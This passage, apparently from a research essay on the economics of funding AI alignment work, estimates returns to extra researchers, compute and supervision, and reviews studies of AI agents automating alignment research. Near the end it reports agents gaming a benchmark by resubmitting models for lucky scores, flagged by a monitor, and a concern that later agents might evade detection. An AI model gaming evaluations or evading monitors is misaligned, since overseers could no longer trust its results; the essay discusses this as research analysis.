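An easy mistake is to treat average output as marginal output, which overstates the value of the next hire by a third at λ = 0.75 and by a factor of two at λ = 0.5.

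It is also easy to count one cause twice. Suppose a funder notices that output rose by only 68% when the field doubled, and works out an elasticity, λ, of 0.75. Weaker recruits may already explain part of that shortfall. If the funder then assumes that the next recruits are half as productive, the estimate falls from 12% to 6%, and part of that reduction may count the recruits' weakness a second time. A separate discount for newcomers makes sense only if λ comes from a comparison that already adjusts for ability.

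A third mistake is to ignore training time. Salaries start at once, but a newcomer may take two or three years to become fully productive. A funder who expects advanced AI within five years should count only the years left after that.

### Whether people are the scarce input

All of these estimates assume that newcomers have enough equipment and supervision. Lorenz Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, estimated that growth in inputs other than labour, such as equipment, accounts for at least 77% of the growth in ideas in the American economy since the early 1960s. Research organisations increased their use of these inputs much faster than they increased their research staff.

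This does not mean that a dollar spent on equipment is worth three times as much as a dollar spent on people. If output has an elasticity of 0.5 to both labour and equipment, a 1% rise in either raises output by the same amount. If labour then grows by 2% a year and equipment by 7%, equipment accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 percentage points of output growth, or 78%, because it grew faster.

In the same example, a field of 600 people that hired 100 more without buying equipment would raise its output by about 8%, even with no duplication. Buying a sixth more equipment as well would bring the rise back to 17%.

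Equipment and people also seem to be poor substitutes for each other. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that adding more of one input leaves a field short of the other. They concluded that research capital has become scarce, and that ideas are not getting harder to find. Ekerdt also found that the two inputs complement each other, and showed that idea growth then slows when one grows much faster than the other.

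Both results cover the whole economy, where research capital includes laboratories and machinery that alignment doesn't need. The closest equivalent in alignment is computing power, and projects need very different amounts of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, mostly tested methods on small models, which took about 30 minutes of training on one processor per method. For larger models, they ran 12 AI agents for a week with eight processors each, or about 16,000 processor-hours per experiment. A university student can afford many of the small experiments but probably none of the large ones.

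People may well be the scarce input at companies with plenty of computing power. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), a project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". This is good evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about a small non-profit or a university group.

Supervision is the other obvious candidate, though there seems to be no count of how many hours alignment mentors have to spare. As a rough calculation, if each of 100 newcomers needs two hours a week from one of the top 20 researchers, each of those leaders loses ten hours, a quarter of a 40-hour week. If the 20 leaders produce 25% of the field's output, the field loses about 6% of its output, half of what the newcomers add at λ = 0.75. If the other 580 researchers shared the supervision instead, each would spend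 about 20 minutes a week on it, and the field would lose less than 1% of its output. The German evidence on doctoral students suggests that the best supervisors benefit their students, so part of the larger loss could be recovered later. But it would be wasteful for the leaders to teach what anyone in the field could.

### AI agents as added labour

A funder can now also pay for AI agents that run experiments on their own. They cost little and need no recruiting, and a company can start another copy whenever it has the computing power. Copies count as extra labour in the idea production function, so their value depends on λ as well as on their ability.

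Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

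In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, ten common faults to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on public benchmarks and sharing their results on a forum. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one benchmark from the agents for a final test. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

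They compared the agents with 28 human researchers who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. For all seven, the agents found something better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct one. The people wrote down an idea but could not test and revise it, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. And the participants may not have been the strongest people in the field, since a researcher at a leading AI company has more time and better reasons to find a good method.

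According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human proposals closed 20%. This comparison also needs caution, because the 85% is an average over the agents' best attempts and the 20% is an average over people. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

### What λ implies for many copies

Neither study varied the number of agents while holding everything else fixed, so neither estimates λ. A few of their results provide indirect evidence about it.

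Wen and colleagues found that nine agents without instructions about where to start soon converged on a handful of similar ideas. Giving each agent a different research direction reduced this duplication, and the team improved faster and reached a higher score. Chen and colleagues tried the same approach by giving five agents five different ideas from humans for fixing one fault, but the variety disappeared after about 20 methods and the final score did not improve. For flattery, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique.

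Sharing results may help. When Chen and colleagues took away the forum, a team of five closed 17.1% of the gap on flattery, compared with 23.3% with the forum. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than those 6.2 percentage points.

The clearest sign of diminishing returns is how scores improved more slowly as runs went on. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. If the score had followed a power law in the agents' total effort, the exponent would be about 0.16, and doubling the effort would raise the score by only 12%. In the larger experiments with 12 agents, one team found its best method 80 hours before the end of the week, and its next 112 attempts were no better. These figures describe longer runs, not larger teams, and no score can go above 100%, so they probably overstate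 diminishing returns in research generally.

A low λ matters less when labour is cheap. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour for human researchers and about $4 an hour for the AI model behind each agent. Assume that one copy of the agent does as much in an hour as one of these people, and that a funder adds copies until the next one costs as much per unit of work as a person. The earlier study's $22 an hour includes computing power for experiments, which a human researcher would also need, so $4 and $22 are rough bounds.

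| λ | Output of 1,000 copies (one copy = 1) | Copies worth running at $4 an hour | At $22 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 178 | over 600,000 | about 680 |
| 0.5 | 32 | about 350 | about 12 |
| 0.2 | 4 | about 12 | 1 |

Hiring 100 more people produced a gain of 8% if λ was 0.5 and 12% if it was 0.75. For copies at $4 an hour, the choice of λ matters far more, because about 350 are worth running at 0.5 and more than 600,000 at 0.75. No published estimate of λ is precise enough to settle which is right, and the value for copies could easily be lower than for people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) points out that agents with the same weights and training may produce more closely correlated work than people do. A thousand copies that check one another's results could all miss the same error, and a company that relied on their agreement could become more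 confident in a system that was still unsafe.

The largest numbers in the table are also unrealistic, because they assume that computing power grows along with the copies. If it stays fixed, and labour and equipment start out equally important, even unlimited labour could raise the combined research input only about fivefold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, or 16-fold with 0.8. These limits are only illustrative, because Growiec and colleagues estimated the elasticities from human researchers and American patents, but a company that starts a thousand agents will still need computing power for their experiments.

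Human attention could run out even sooner. The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. A monitoring system flagged 39 of them as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues think that current agents do not try hard to avoid detection, but that later ones might.

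Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main constraint, and the August study contains a clear example. A team of agents working against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The team had not worked on two related benchmarks, where the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on attempts to get around safety rules, with three teams of eight agents and 453 tested methods. On benchmarks that the teams had not worked on, the winning methods did no better on average than the untrained model. One person who designed a second good test could have helped much more than extra copies working against the same benchmark, which would probably have made little difference.
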